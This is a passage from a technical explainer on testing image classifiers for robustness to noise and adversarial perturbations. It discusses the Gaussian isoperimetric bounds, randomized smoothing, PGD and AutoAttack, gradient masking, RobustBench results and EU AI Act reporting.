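This follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. If all regions containing a given share of the noise are widened by the same margin, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat surface) gains the least additional noise. Errors are therefore farthest from the other noisy copies when they fill a half-space. The surface of that half-space is σ · z(μ) from the original image. Half of the noise vectors point towards the surface and half point away from it, so the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is also σ · z(μ). If the errors are in scattered pockets or behind a curved boundary, the median distance can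 only be shorter.

The theorem applies to the noisy copies, but an attacker usually starts from the original. To draw a conclusion about the original, the tester still has to assume something about the decision boundary.

Ford and colleagues measured how close real networks come to this limit. For each test image, they made 1,000 noisy copies, ran a 200-step attack from each copy and took the median distance. For all five networks, this median was already near the maximum that the error rate allowed. Developers therefore have little room to move errors further from noisy images without also reducing the error rate in noise. Large increases in distance require extremely low error rates. At σ = 0.6, the rate must be below 10⁻¹⁵ for the median distance to exceed 5.

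The inequality works only in one direction, from a known error rate to an upper limit on the distance to the nearest error. If the tester sees no errors, the true rate may be zero or just very small, so the inequality gives no useful limit.

### Twenty million correct answers on two spheres

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies a problem in which the true class of every point is known exactly. The data lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the model predicts which sphere a point is on. Random testing here means drawing new data points instead of adding noise to one image, but the geometry is similar because Gaussian noise around an image also lies close to a sphere.

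For this problem, Gilmer and colleagues prove that a model with an error rate of μ on the inner sphere must have errors close to most of the sphere's points. In n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most of the order of z(μ)/√n. This average is largest when the errors form a cap, the part of the sphere beyond a flat cut. Each coordinate of a random point on the sphere is approximately normal with standard deviation 1/√n, so a cap with a share μ of the surface begins at a height of about z(μ)/√n above the equator. With an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions, this height is only 0.10. Nearly all points of a high-dimensional sphere are close to the equator and therefore close to the cap. They trained 60 networks of three designs, and wherever they could measure an error rate, the distances were close to the theoretical maximum.

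One of their networks made no errors on 20 million random test points. They then attacked it with a search that kept each point on its own sphere, so the point's true class could not change the way an altered photograph's might. The search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

A simpler network shows how a model can be right so often and still have errors nearby. It squares weighted sums of the inputs, so its decision boundary is an ellipsoid,

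α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1,

where the z values are the coordinates of the point after a rotation. The network is free of errors only if every coefficient α is between 1/1.3², or 0.59, and 1. After training on a million points, it made no errors on 20 million random ones, although 325 of its 500 coefficients were outside that range. A random point has a little of every coordinate, so coefficients that are too high and too low cancel out. An attacker can move the point towards the axes with the worst coefficients.

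Gilmer and colleagues estimate this network's error rate at about 10⁻²⁰, though a caption in the same paper gives 10⁻¹¹. Even at 10⁻¹¹, a tester would need about 100 billion draws to expect one error. The same design learned all 500 coefficients correctly when it trained on a continuous supply of new points, so the errors were avoidable.

The bound based on ordinary test error does not hold for handwritten digits, because they vary mostly in a few directions, whereas points on a sphere vary equally in all of them. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error region that contained 1% of the MNIST digits and was on average 6.59 away from them. A real convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. Such a network could become much more robust without becoming more accurate. Gaussian noise around a single image varies equally in all directions,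 so the version of the bound that Ford and colleagues use still holds for real images.

### Training on noise, training on attacks

If noise errors and adversarial errors have the same source, training against either should reduce both. Consistent with this, Ford and colleagues found that noise training and adversarial training each increased both the amount of noise a network could tolerate and the distance to its nearest error. Noise training increased noise tolerance more, and adversarial training increased the distance more.

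They also tested the networks on Hendrycks and Dietterich's corruption benchmark, which applies each corruption at five levels of severity. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy averaged over the five levels.

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Noise training, σ up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the benchmark | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Speckle noise | 62.8% | 81.8% | 91.1% |
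| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| JPEG compression | 77.2% | 85.4% | 90.0% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Reduced contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |

Adversarial training and noise training both improved accuracy on noise, glass blur and compression but reduced it considerably on fog and contrast. At the most severe contrast level, accuracy was 86% with ordinary training, 55% with adversarial training and 19% with noise training. Training on stronger noise, with σ up to 0.4, lowered the benchmark average to 74.7%, below the ordinary network's. The shared cause that Ford and colleagues propose therefore explains errors on noise and small perturbations much better than errors on corruptions in general.

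Adversarial training can even make a network less accurate under noise. A well-known adversarially trained network for MNIST digits classified 78% of images correctly under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, compared with 97% for an ordinary network. Under pepper noise, it classified 28% correctly, compared with 81% for the ordinary network. Ford and colleagues attribute this to thresholding, in which the network treats each pixel as either black or white. If the threshold is 0.5, an attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.3 can't turn a black pixel white. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 has no such limit and pushes about one black pixel in twenty over the threshold.

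Small details of the test procedure can matter as much as the training. A noise-trained ImageNet network classified 57% of images correctly under the strongest Gaussian noise when Ford and colleagues added the noise in memory. It scored 10% on the benchmark's published files, which store the noisy images as JPEGs, although people can hardly see the difference between the two versions.

### Noise tests as a check on defences

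Ford and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a defence against attacks also report its results on a corruption benchmark. Finding the exact distance to the nearest error is intractable in general, and many published defences turned out to have been evaluated with weak attacks. A noise test takes little compute and is hard to get wrong in the same way.

They demonstrated this on several published ImageNet defences, including JPEG compression, reduced colour depth and random resizing. These had seemed effective because of gradient masking. Noise tests don't use gradients, so masking can't distort their results. None of the defences improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. If the developers had run this test, they would have had reason to doubt their defences.

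The digit network resisted small max-norm attacks but did badly in noise, so this warning can be a false alarm. Good noise results are even weaker evidence, because training on noise can produce them directly. The advice is sound if developers use the benchmark alongside attacks, to catch defences that only appear to work.

### Randomized smoothing

Noise can provide a guarantee against attacks if the user changes the classifier. Randomized smoothing replaces a network f with a new classifier g, which runs f on many copies of an image, each with its own random Gaussian noise, and returns the most frequent answer.

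Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight guarantee for this procedure. Suppose f gives the winning class on a share p of all possible noisy copies, with p above one half. In its simplest form, the guarantee is that no perturbation with an L2 length below

R = σ · z(1 − p)

changes the answer of g. The reasoning again depends on half-spaces. When an attacker shifts the image, the cloud of noisy copies shifts with it, and some of them leave the region where f gives the winning class. Of all regions with share p, the one that loses the most is a half-space with its edge at right angles to the shift. Even in that case, the share stays above one half until the shift reaches R.

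For the photograph that survived 10,000 draws, f fails on at most 3 in 10,000 noisy copies, with 95% confidence. The formula then gives an R of 0.34, the same distance that the noise test supported for a flat boundary. For g, the result holds whatever the shape of f's boundary. If f has a tiny region of errors at a distance of 0.05, an attacker can still move the photograph into it and fool f. But g adds noise to the attacked photograph first, and nearly all of the noisy copies fall outside that region. The guarantee therefore protects users who run the vote, but not those who use f alone.

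The vote takes a lot of computation, because 10,000 copies require 10,000 runs of the network. A larger σ lowers the share of votes needed to guarantee a given radius, but f then has to classify much noisier pictures. For a radius of 0.5, σ = 0.1 requires about ten million unanimous votes, while σ = 0.5 requires a share of 84%. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of their ImageNet classifier's answers as correct under all perturbations shorter than 0.5. A perturbation of that length that changes all 150,528 colour values of a photograph equally changes each by only a third of an 8-bit step.

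*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) points out that Gaussian smoothing guarantees robustness only within a ball in L2 distance. Researchers have tried other noise distributions to obtain guarantees over regions of other shapes. The overview also describes work that increased the guaranteed radii by training the underlying network on attacks as well as noise.

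A certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, and the answer may be wrong. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) measures the strength of an attack on a smoothed classifier by the radius around the altered image within which the vote certifiably returns the same wrong class.

### Correct answers on most perturbations

Some users don't need a guarantee against every perturbation. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) defines a weaker goal with a tolerance ρ. A model is probabilistically robust on an image if it answers correctly for at least a fraction 1 − ρ of the perturbations drawn from a stated distribution. With ρ = 0.01, it may fail on at most one perturbation in a hundred. A model's score is the share of test images on which it meets this standard.

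Their main reason for relaxing the goal is that adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. They analyse two classes with Gaussian distributions in d dimensions and draw perturbations uniformly from a ball of radius ε. For any fixed tolerance above zero, the accuracy that the best linear classifier must lose shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, but with zero tolerance the loss doesn't shrink as d grows.

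The flat-boundary model explains why the weaker goal is so easy to meet. If a share ρ of the ball lies beyond a flat boundary, the boundary is about ε · z(ρ)/√d from the centre. With 3,072 dimensions and ρ = 0.01, that distance is 0.042ε. Being right on 99% of perturbations up to size ε is then no harder than being right on all perturbations up to about 4% of that size. Allowing errors on only one in a million perturbations raises the 4% to only about 9%.

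To train for this goal, Robey and colleagues draw random perturbations of each training image and reduce the loss on the worst share of them. They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255 per colour value:

| Training | Unaltered images | Random perturbations | Images meeting the 99% standard | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 91.3% | 79.2% | 1.3% |
| Random perturbations | 94.2% | 91.2% | 79.2% | 1.1% |
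| Robey and colleagues' method | 93.8% | 93.8% | 88.6% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial | 84.4% | 84.2% | 82.3% | 47.1% |

Robey and colleagues' method did best on probabilistic robustness, the goal they set, but left the network unprotected against attacks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training is usually better even for probabilistic robustness. Much of the disagreement arises because Robey and colleagues count all test images, while Zhang and colleagues leave out those that the network misclassifies without noise. Dividing the third column by the first to exclude those images gives roughly 94% for Robey and colleagues' method and 98% for adversarial training. An adversarially trained network classifies fewer images correctly, but noise rarely changes its correct answers.

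Probabilistic robustness is the right goal when nobody is searching for errors, the tester knows the noise distribution, and occasional failures are acceptable. The acceptable failure rate should reflect how often the system runs. A camera system that analyses 30 frames per second and fails on one noisy frame in 10,000 makes about eleven errors an hour. When the noise distribution is unknown, *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* proposes learning a deliberately unfavourable one and measuring the error rate under it.

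### Noise and attack scores for the same networks

In their 2025 benchmark, Zhang and colleagues ran both kinds of test on 229 trained models, so the results can be compared directly. The table shows results for one network design on CIFAR-10. The noise scores are for uniform noise of the stated radius and count only images that the network classified correctly without noise. "Worst-case sampling" is the benchmark's version of Robey and colleagues' method, and "hybrid" training uses attacks to find large regions of errors.

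| Training | Unaltered images | Noise, radius 0.03 | Noise, radius 0.12 | Strongest attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 97.6% | 47.1% | 0% |
| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 0% |
| Worst-case sampling | 89.9% | 98.7% | 68.3% | 0% |
| Hybrid | 86.4% | 99.7% | 95.5% | 44.0% |
| Adversarial | 83.8% | 99.6% | 94.9% | 46.3% |

At radius 0.03, all five noise scores are within about two percentage points of one another, although the attack scores range from 0% to 46%. At radius 0.12, the noise scores clearly distinguish the networks that resist attacks. We would expect this from the flat-boundary model, since stronger noise reaches more distant boundaries. A tester who can run only noise tests should therefore increase the noise until the models begin to fail, and compare them at that level.

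Scores of 99% under noise and 0% under attack are consistent with Ford and colleagues' argument. Uniform noise of radius 0.03 has a standard deviation of 0.017, so if the boundary is flat, even a million draws without an error would suggest only that it is at least about 0.08 away. An attacker who changes every colour value by 0.03 produces a perturbation of length 1.66, about twenty times that distance. The difference in scale also helps explain why Ford and colleagues found that noise training moderately improves robustness, while this table shows zeros. They trained on much stronger noise and measured smaller attacks.

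Across seven image collections and ten network designs, including transformers, Zhang and colleagues found that adversarial training also improved noise scores, while training on random perturbations left accuracy under strong attacks near zero. They cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for separate training methods for probabilistic robustness.

That suggestion does not account for users who face only mild noise. Multiplying the first column by a noise score gives the approximate share of all test images that a network still classifies correctly under that noise. At radius 0.03, this share is 93% for the noise-trained network and 84% for the adversarially trained one. At radius 0.12, the adversarially trained network does better, with 80% compared with 66%. Without an attacker, the better choice depends on how strong the noise will be.

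Attack scores also depend on which attack is used. The network trained with worst-case sampling classified 33% of images correctly under a common 20-step gradient attack, but none under a different 20-step attack. The first result alone would make the network look considerably robust.

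## How to test a model along its weak directions

Two 20-step attacks can leave the same network with accuracies of 33% and 0% because an attack-based test is a search that can fail. The test must find a direction, in a space of thousands of dimensions, in which a perturbation of the permitted size causes an error, and this is much harder than choosing a perturbation of that size.

### Projected gradient descent

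The standard search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps and corrects its direction along the way. With a max-norm budget of ε, it works like this:

1. Start at a random point within the budget around the image.
2. Compute the loss gradient at the current point.
3. Move every colour value by a small amount α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
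4. Project the result back into the budget. If a value now differs from the original by more than ε, reduce the difference to ε, and clip values outside the permitted range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then classify the result.
6. If the answer is still correct, start again from another random point.

Suppose the budget is 8 levels on the 8-bit scale and each step is 2 levels. If a colour value started at 120 and has reached 127, another step up would take it to 129, so the projection sets it to 128. With an L2 budget, the attacker steps along the gradient itself. If the perturbation becomes longer than ε, the projection shortens it to ε without changing its direction.

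The attack needs enough steps to move a pixel value across the whole allowed range. With a budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255, a value that starts at the lower limit needs eight steps to reach the upper limit. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) used 100 steps of this size with the same budget on CIFAR-10.

Restarts help because the search can get stuck at a point where every small step lowers the loss but the model's answer is still correct. If each restart has an independent 10% chance of finding an error, ten restarts have about a 65% chance of finding at least one. PGD picks only the starting point of each search at random, unlike a noise test, which picks the final perturbation that way.

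### What AutoAttack adds

Running PGD with an unsuitable step size or loss can make a weak model look robust. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, is a fixed set of four attacks that need no tuning for each model. According to Talluri, Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defended models and found lower robust accuracy in all but one, often by more than ten percentage points.

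Two of the four attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One of them maximises the usual training loss, but this can fail when a network is very confident. Suppose the correct class leads by 2 points. Multiplying all the network's scores by 100 leaves every answer the same, but it raises the lead to 200 points and lowers the probability of the wrong class to about 10⁻⁸⁷. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds that to zero, so the loss gradient is zero and the attack cannot move.

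The other version of PGD avoids this problem with a loss based on a ratio. The ratio is the correct class's lead over the strongest wrong class, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change it.

The third attack, FAB, looks for the shortest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, changes randomly placed squares in the image and keeps the changes that bring the model closer to an error, so it doesn't need gradients.

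*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) gives AutoAttack's settings as 100 iterations and five restarts. Some researchers run a shorter version. For example, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out the FAB attack as too weak to matter for its models and uses only a quarter of the test images. Its accuracies are about half a percentage point higher than those in the public ranking.

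An image counts as robust only if every attack fails on it. Suppose one attack fools 40 of 100 images and another fools 35, including ten that the first attack missed. Accuracy is 60% under the first attack and 65% under the second, but together they fool 50 images, so robust accuracy is at most 50%.

Averaging accuracy over attacks would hide a model's weakness to particular ones. In a 2017 competition for defences on ImageNet, the winning entry classified 95.3% of attacked images correctly on average, but only 11.8% under some attacks, which are the ones a real attacker would use.

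### Why the result is an upper bound

True robust accuracy is the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. A failed attack doesn't prove that an image is robust, so the measured accuracy is only an upper bound. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* notes that a stronger, undiscovered attack could lower it.

Only a proof can give a lower bound on a model's true robust accuracy. RobustBench, the public ranking of robust models, includes a small CIFAR-10 network with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24%. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 32.64%, so the true value on those test images is known to within 0.4 percentage points. But the network classified only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. The ranking gives no proven lower bound for its most robust networks.

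### Gradient masking

Training a network against an attack can make the attack fail in two ways. The training may move the network's errors beyond the attack's perturbation limit, or, in what is called gradient masking, it may change the loss so that the attack no longer finds errors that are still within the limit.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) reports this in an Inception v3 network for ImageNet. Kurakin and other colleagues had earlier trained the network on a one-step attack, which follows the sign of the gradient towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. The table compares that network with an ordinary one. All the attacks could change each colour value by up to 16/256.

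| Attack | Error, ordinary network | Error, network trained on one-step attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One gradient step, computed on Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| Random half-step, then a gradient half-step | 80.0% | 64.8% |

Training nearly solved the problem for the one-step attack, but other attacks still worked. Perturbations made for a different network fooled the trained network more often than those made for it, and a random half-step before the gradient step raised the error rate to 64.8%. Starting with a random half-step even worked better than starting with a gradient step, so the network's gradient at the original image was a less useful starting direction than a random one.

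Tramèr and colleagues mapped the loss around a test image to see why. One axis followed the sign of the trained network's own gradient, and the other followed the sign of the gradient from another Inception network whose perturbations transferred to the trained one. The loss curved sharply near the image, so the gradient there was a poor guide to the loss further away.

A function of one variable shows how this can happen. Suppose the loss at a distance t along some direction is

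t − 0.001 · sin(2000t).

Moving forward by 0.03 raises the loss by about 0.03, because the ripple adds or subtracts at most 0.001. But at t = 0 the slope is 1 − 2 = −1, so an attack that follows the gradient moves backwards and lowers the loss. A small random step moves the attack to another part of the ripple, where the slope is positive about two thirds of the time.

The other measurements are consistent with this. The one-step attack achieved 19% of the iterative attack's loss in the ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% in the trained network. The average cosine between the one-step and iterative perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The gradient was longer on average in the trained network (0.17) than in the ordinary one (0.10), so the loss had not become flat.

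Training had also weakened the attack in general. One-step perturbations computed on the trained network fooled Inception v4 31.1% of the time, compared with 39.2% for those computed on the ordinary Inception v3. The trained network had therefore learned to produce perturbations that leave images easier to classify, even for a network with no defence.

Masking can also distort the measured count of perpendicular adversarial directions around an image. Tramèr and colleagues extended their counting method to the max norm and searched for up to 100 directions around each of 500 images. On the trained network, with a budget of at least 10/256, they found no directions for about 80% of the images and at least 90 for most of the others. A count of zero may only mean that the gradient used for the search pointed the wrong way.

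A mild noise test does not reveal masking, because even an undefended network passes it. A masked network can therefore pass a noise test and withstand a weak attack, yet still be easy for an attacker to fool.

As a remedy, Tramèr and colleagues propose ensemble adversarial training, which adds perturbations made for other, fixed networks to the training images. The network in training can't weaken those perturbations by changing its own gradients. For a larger network, Inception ResNet v2, this reduced the highest error rate under transferred attacks from 34.5% to 27.0%. But multi-step attacks that used the network's own gradients still succeeded about as often as before, which testing with transferred perturbations alone would not have revealed.

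### Checks that expose a failed search

Nicholas Carlini and eight colleagues published a widely used guide to such tests, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, in 2019. Several simple checks can reveal that an attack has failed, and each tests for a property that any working search must have.

An attack should cause more errors than random noise of the same size. If it doesn't, the search has not found a useful direction. For a max-norm budget, the fairest comparison is noise that moves each value by exactly +ε or −ε, because noise drawn uniformly between −ε and +ε has a smaller L2 norm.

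The attack's success rate should rise with the budget. Every perturbation allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so true robust accuracy can't be higher at 8/255. If the measured accuracy is higher, the attack has missed errors that it found at 4/255. A common cause is a one-step attack that always uses the full budget and jumps over a narrow region of errors.

With a very large budget, accuracy should fall to zero. If colour values range from 0 to 1 and the max-norm budget is 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The model gives that grey image a single answer, which is wrong for all classes but one. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so robust accuracy at this budget is at most 10%, and an attack that leaves 30% has certainly missed errors. At a budget of 1, the attacker can replace any image with any other, so accuracy must be zero for every model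 that gives more than one answer.

Attacks that use the model's own gradients should do at least as well as attacks without gradients or attacks transferred from other models. Having the gradients can't make the best possible attack weaker, because an attacker can always ignore them. In the table above, the ordinary network passes this check, but the Inception v3 network trained on one-step attacks fails it, because the transferred attack caused more errors (36.3%) than the direct one (26.6%).

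RobustBench describes another example, a network that keeps only the strongest signals in each layer and sets the rest to zero. AutoAttack left it with 18.50% accuracy. One more restart of a gradient attack and 30 restarts of Square Attack reduced that to 7.40%.

By the end of the test, adding more steps or restarts should also barely change the measured accuracy. If accuracy is still falling when the tester stops, the reported figure depends mainly on how much computing the tester did. A plot of accuracy against the number of steps shows whether accuracy has levelled off.

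A failed check proves that something is wrong with the attack, but passing every check doesn't prove that the model is robust, because all the attacks may miss the same adversarial perturbations.

Talluri tries to automate the search for masking. His software raises a warning when the average length of the loss gradient exceeds 0.1, and it also compares attacks with and without access to the model. He reports that the full procedure detected 92% of twelve known cases of masking, but he had chosen the gradient threshold using those same cases. Gradient length is also a doubtful sign of masking in principle, because it can be large when the gradient points straight at a non-robust network's errors and can be zero when a network's scores are inflated and its errors are hidden. Of Talluri's ten CIFAR-10 models, the warning flagged the two least robust, as a simple measure of the loss's steepness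 would.

### Attacks designed for one defence

AutoAttack runs the same way on every model, but an attacker can study a particular defence and adapt to it. MeanSparse, a component added to networks after adversarial training, did worse against such an adaptive attack. It removes small variations of each internal feature around its average, so these variations don't affect the output and no gradient passes through them.

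The adaptive attack runs the network unchanged to get the output, but replaces the blocking component with a smooth substitute when it computes the gradient. The attack reduced the accuracy of the best MeanSparse network on CIFAR-10 from 75.28% to 73.10%. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, RobustBench records a drop from 44.78% to 42.25% for the same reason.

An even larger correction reversed the conclusion about a defence that added a component based on differential equations to an existing robust network. Under AutoAttack, the new network's accuracy was 71.28%, nearly five percentage points above the original's 66.56%. Perturbations transferred from the original network then reduced the new network's accuracy to 64.20%, below that of the original.

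Adaptive attacks take a lot of work, and *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the ranking of the same name, argues that nobody can standardise them. The ranking instead accepts only certain kinds of model so that a fixed set of attacks stays reasonably reliable. The paper also invites outside researchers to submit adaptive results, especially for models where AutoAttack detects signs of trouble.

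When a defence has a random component, the gradient differs from one run to the next, so an attacker should average it over many runs. Talluri describes work on diffusion purification, a defence that adds noise to an image and removes it with a generative model before classification. Earlier evaluations had used inaccurate gradients and too few random draws, and the apparent robustness collapsed when researchers corrected both.

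### Directions that a single norm leaves out

Even a perfect search covers only the perturbations within its budget, and the norm determines which ones those are. The L1 norm sums the magnitudes of all the changes. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a max norm of 0.031 and an L1 norm of 96. Changing ten values from 0 to 1 gives a max norm of 1 but an L1 norm of only 10. A max-norm budget of 8/255 allows the faint change to the whole image and excludes the large change to ten values, while an L1 budget of 10 does the opposite.

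Two linear classifiers can therefore be equally robust in one norm but not in another. Suppose one has 3,072 weights of magnitude 0.01, and the other has 100 weights of magnitude 0.307 and the rest zero. Their weights have the same total magnitude, so a max-norm attack of 8/255 shifts both scores by 0.96, and a tester who used only that norm would see no difference. An L1 attack of size 10 shifts the first score by 0.1 and the second by about 3.1.

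Talluri tested ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench under several kinds of perturbation. On average, a model's mean accuracy across all the kinds was 12.3 percentage points lower than its accuracy under max-norm attacks, and its accuracy under the worst kind was 23.5 points lower. L1 was the worst kind for all four models whose results he shows in detail. His abstract describes 23.5 points as the gap between average and worst-case robustness, but that gap is 11.2 points in his results.

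These numbers are best treated as rough. Talluri lists several budgets for each norm, from 1 to 10 for L1, without stating which ones produced the headline figures, and a larger budget would increase the drop. Three of the ten model names appear with accuracies that differ from those on RobustBench. One is listed at 71.07%, which is the accuracy of a different network. Talluri also gives the time for a full AutoAttack run as about 360 seconds per model in one place and 1,080 seconds or more in another.

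The general finding is still plausible, since all ten models come from a ranking for max-norm attacks. The evaluation used only one attack for L1 and two for L2, but stronger attacks at the same budgets could only have lowered the accuracy further.

Accuracy under the worst single norm can also overstate robustness to an attacker who chooses the norm for each image. If a model is robust on 60% of images under max-norm attacks and on 50% under L2 attacks, it may be robust to both on as many as 50% or as few as 10%. A tester should therefore record which images the model classifies correctly under every attack and report their share. Talluri cites a 2023 benchmark that tested 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths and found that accuracy under the worst attack was below that of random guessing.

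### Robust accuracy in 2026

As of 2 April 2026, the highest accuracy under attack on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 with a max-norm budget of 8/255 was 73.71%. A large convolutional network from 2024, trained with 300 million additional synthetic images, achieved this result. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still listed the network first in June. The network classifies 93.68% of unaltered images correctly, so known attacks turn a correct answer into a wrong one for about 20% of all test images.

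*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) instead gives 75.28% as the highest robust accuracy. That is the MeanSparse network's accuracy under AutoAttack, which the adaptive attack later reduced to 73.10%. This small difference changes which network ranks first.

Aleksander Madry and colleagues, who established adversarial training with PGD, have a 2018 entry in the ranking with a robust accuracy of 44.04%. The record rose by about 30 percentage points in six years, but the ranking has no networks newer than 2024. On CIFAR-100, the best known robust accuracy is only 42.66%.

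Bunzel compared robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar design. The robust models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images. For about half of the 186 models in his wider study, he had no accuracy figure for an ordinarily trained network of exactly the same design, so he used a related one. When he used only exact matches, the gap on CIFAR-10 was similar, at 7.9 points.

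### What to report for sensor noise, rare failures and attackers

For sensor noise, the report should give the error rate under noise like that produced by the sensor. It should state the noise's distribution and strength, and also how the images were stored, because compression can change the result. The tester should also increase the noise until the model begins to fail, and give separate error rates for individual images where possible. The tester doesn't need to run an attack if nobody can manipulate the input.

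Ruling out rare failures takes many more draws. In the earlier example, 10,000 draws without an error put an upper bound of about 3 in 10,000 on the error rate. By the same calculation, showing that a system fails less than once in a million images takes about three million draws without an error. The draws must also cover the images the system will meet in use, since three million noisy copies of one photograph provide little evidence about any other.

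For a particular image, an attack can make a rare failure much easier to measure. Suppose it finds a flat boundary at a distance of 5σ in direction u. Gaussian noise crosses that boundary about once in 3.5 million draws. The tester can shift the centre of the noise by 5σ along u, so that half of the draws cross. To correct for the shift, each error gets the weight

exp(−5t + 12.5),

where t is the length of the noise along u, measured in units of σ. The weight is the ratio between how often the original noise and the shifted noise produce that draw. The average weight, counting correct answers as zero, estimates the original error rate. About 570 draws give a standard error of 10%, while ordinary noise would need about 350 million.

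This method, called importance sampling, works well only if the attack has found the region that causes most of the errors. If other regions cause more of them, the shifted noise will rarely reach those regions and the estimate will usually be too low. The tester should therefore repeat the estimate with different attack directions and also run an ordinary noise test.

A report on adversarial robustness should first describe what the attacker can change and how much they know about the model. It should then give accuracy on unaltered images, accuracy under attack at several budgets in every relevant norm, and the share of images the model classifies correctly under every attack. It should also include the number of steps and restarts, the results of the checks for masking, and a description of any attack designed for that particular defence. The result should be stated as "these attacks found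 no error on 60% of images", because "60% of images are robust" would require a proof.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also separates accidental failures from attacks. It requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. One paragraph covers errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, while another covers attempts by unauthorised third parties to exploit the system's vulnerabilities and mentions adversarial examples. A noise test can help show that a system copes with faults such as a noisy sensor, but it is poor evidence that the system resists adversarial examples.

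Talluri points out that the article does not specify how to test for robustness, so the same model could look safe or vulnerable depending on the method. He writes that the duties for high-risk systems begin in August 2026, but the EU has since postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*The National Law Review*, "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", July 2026).
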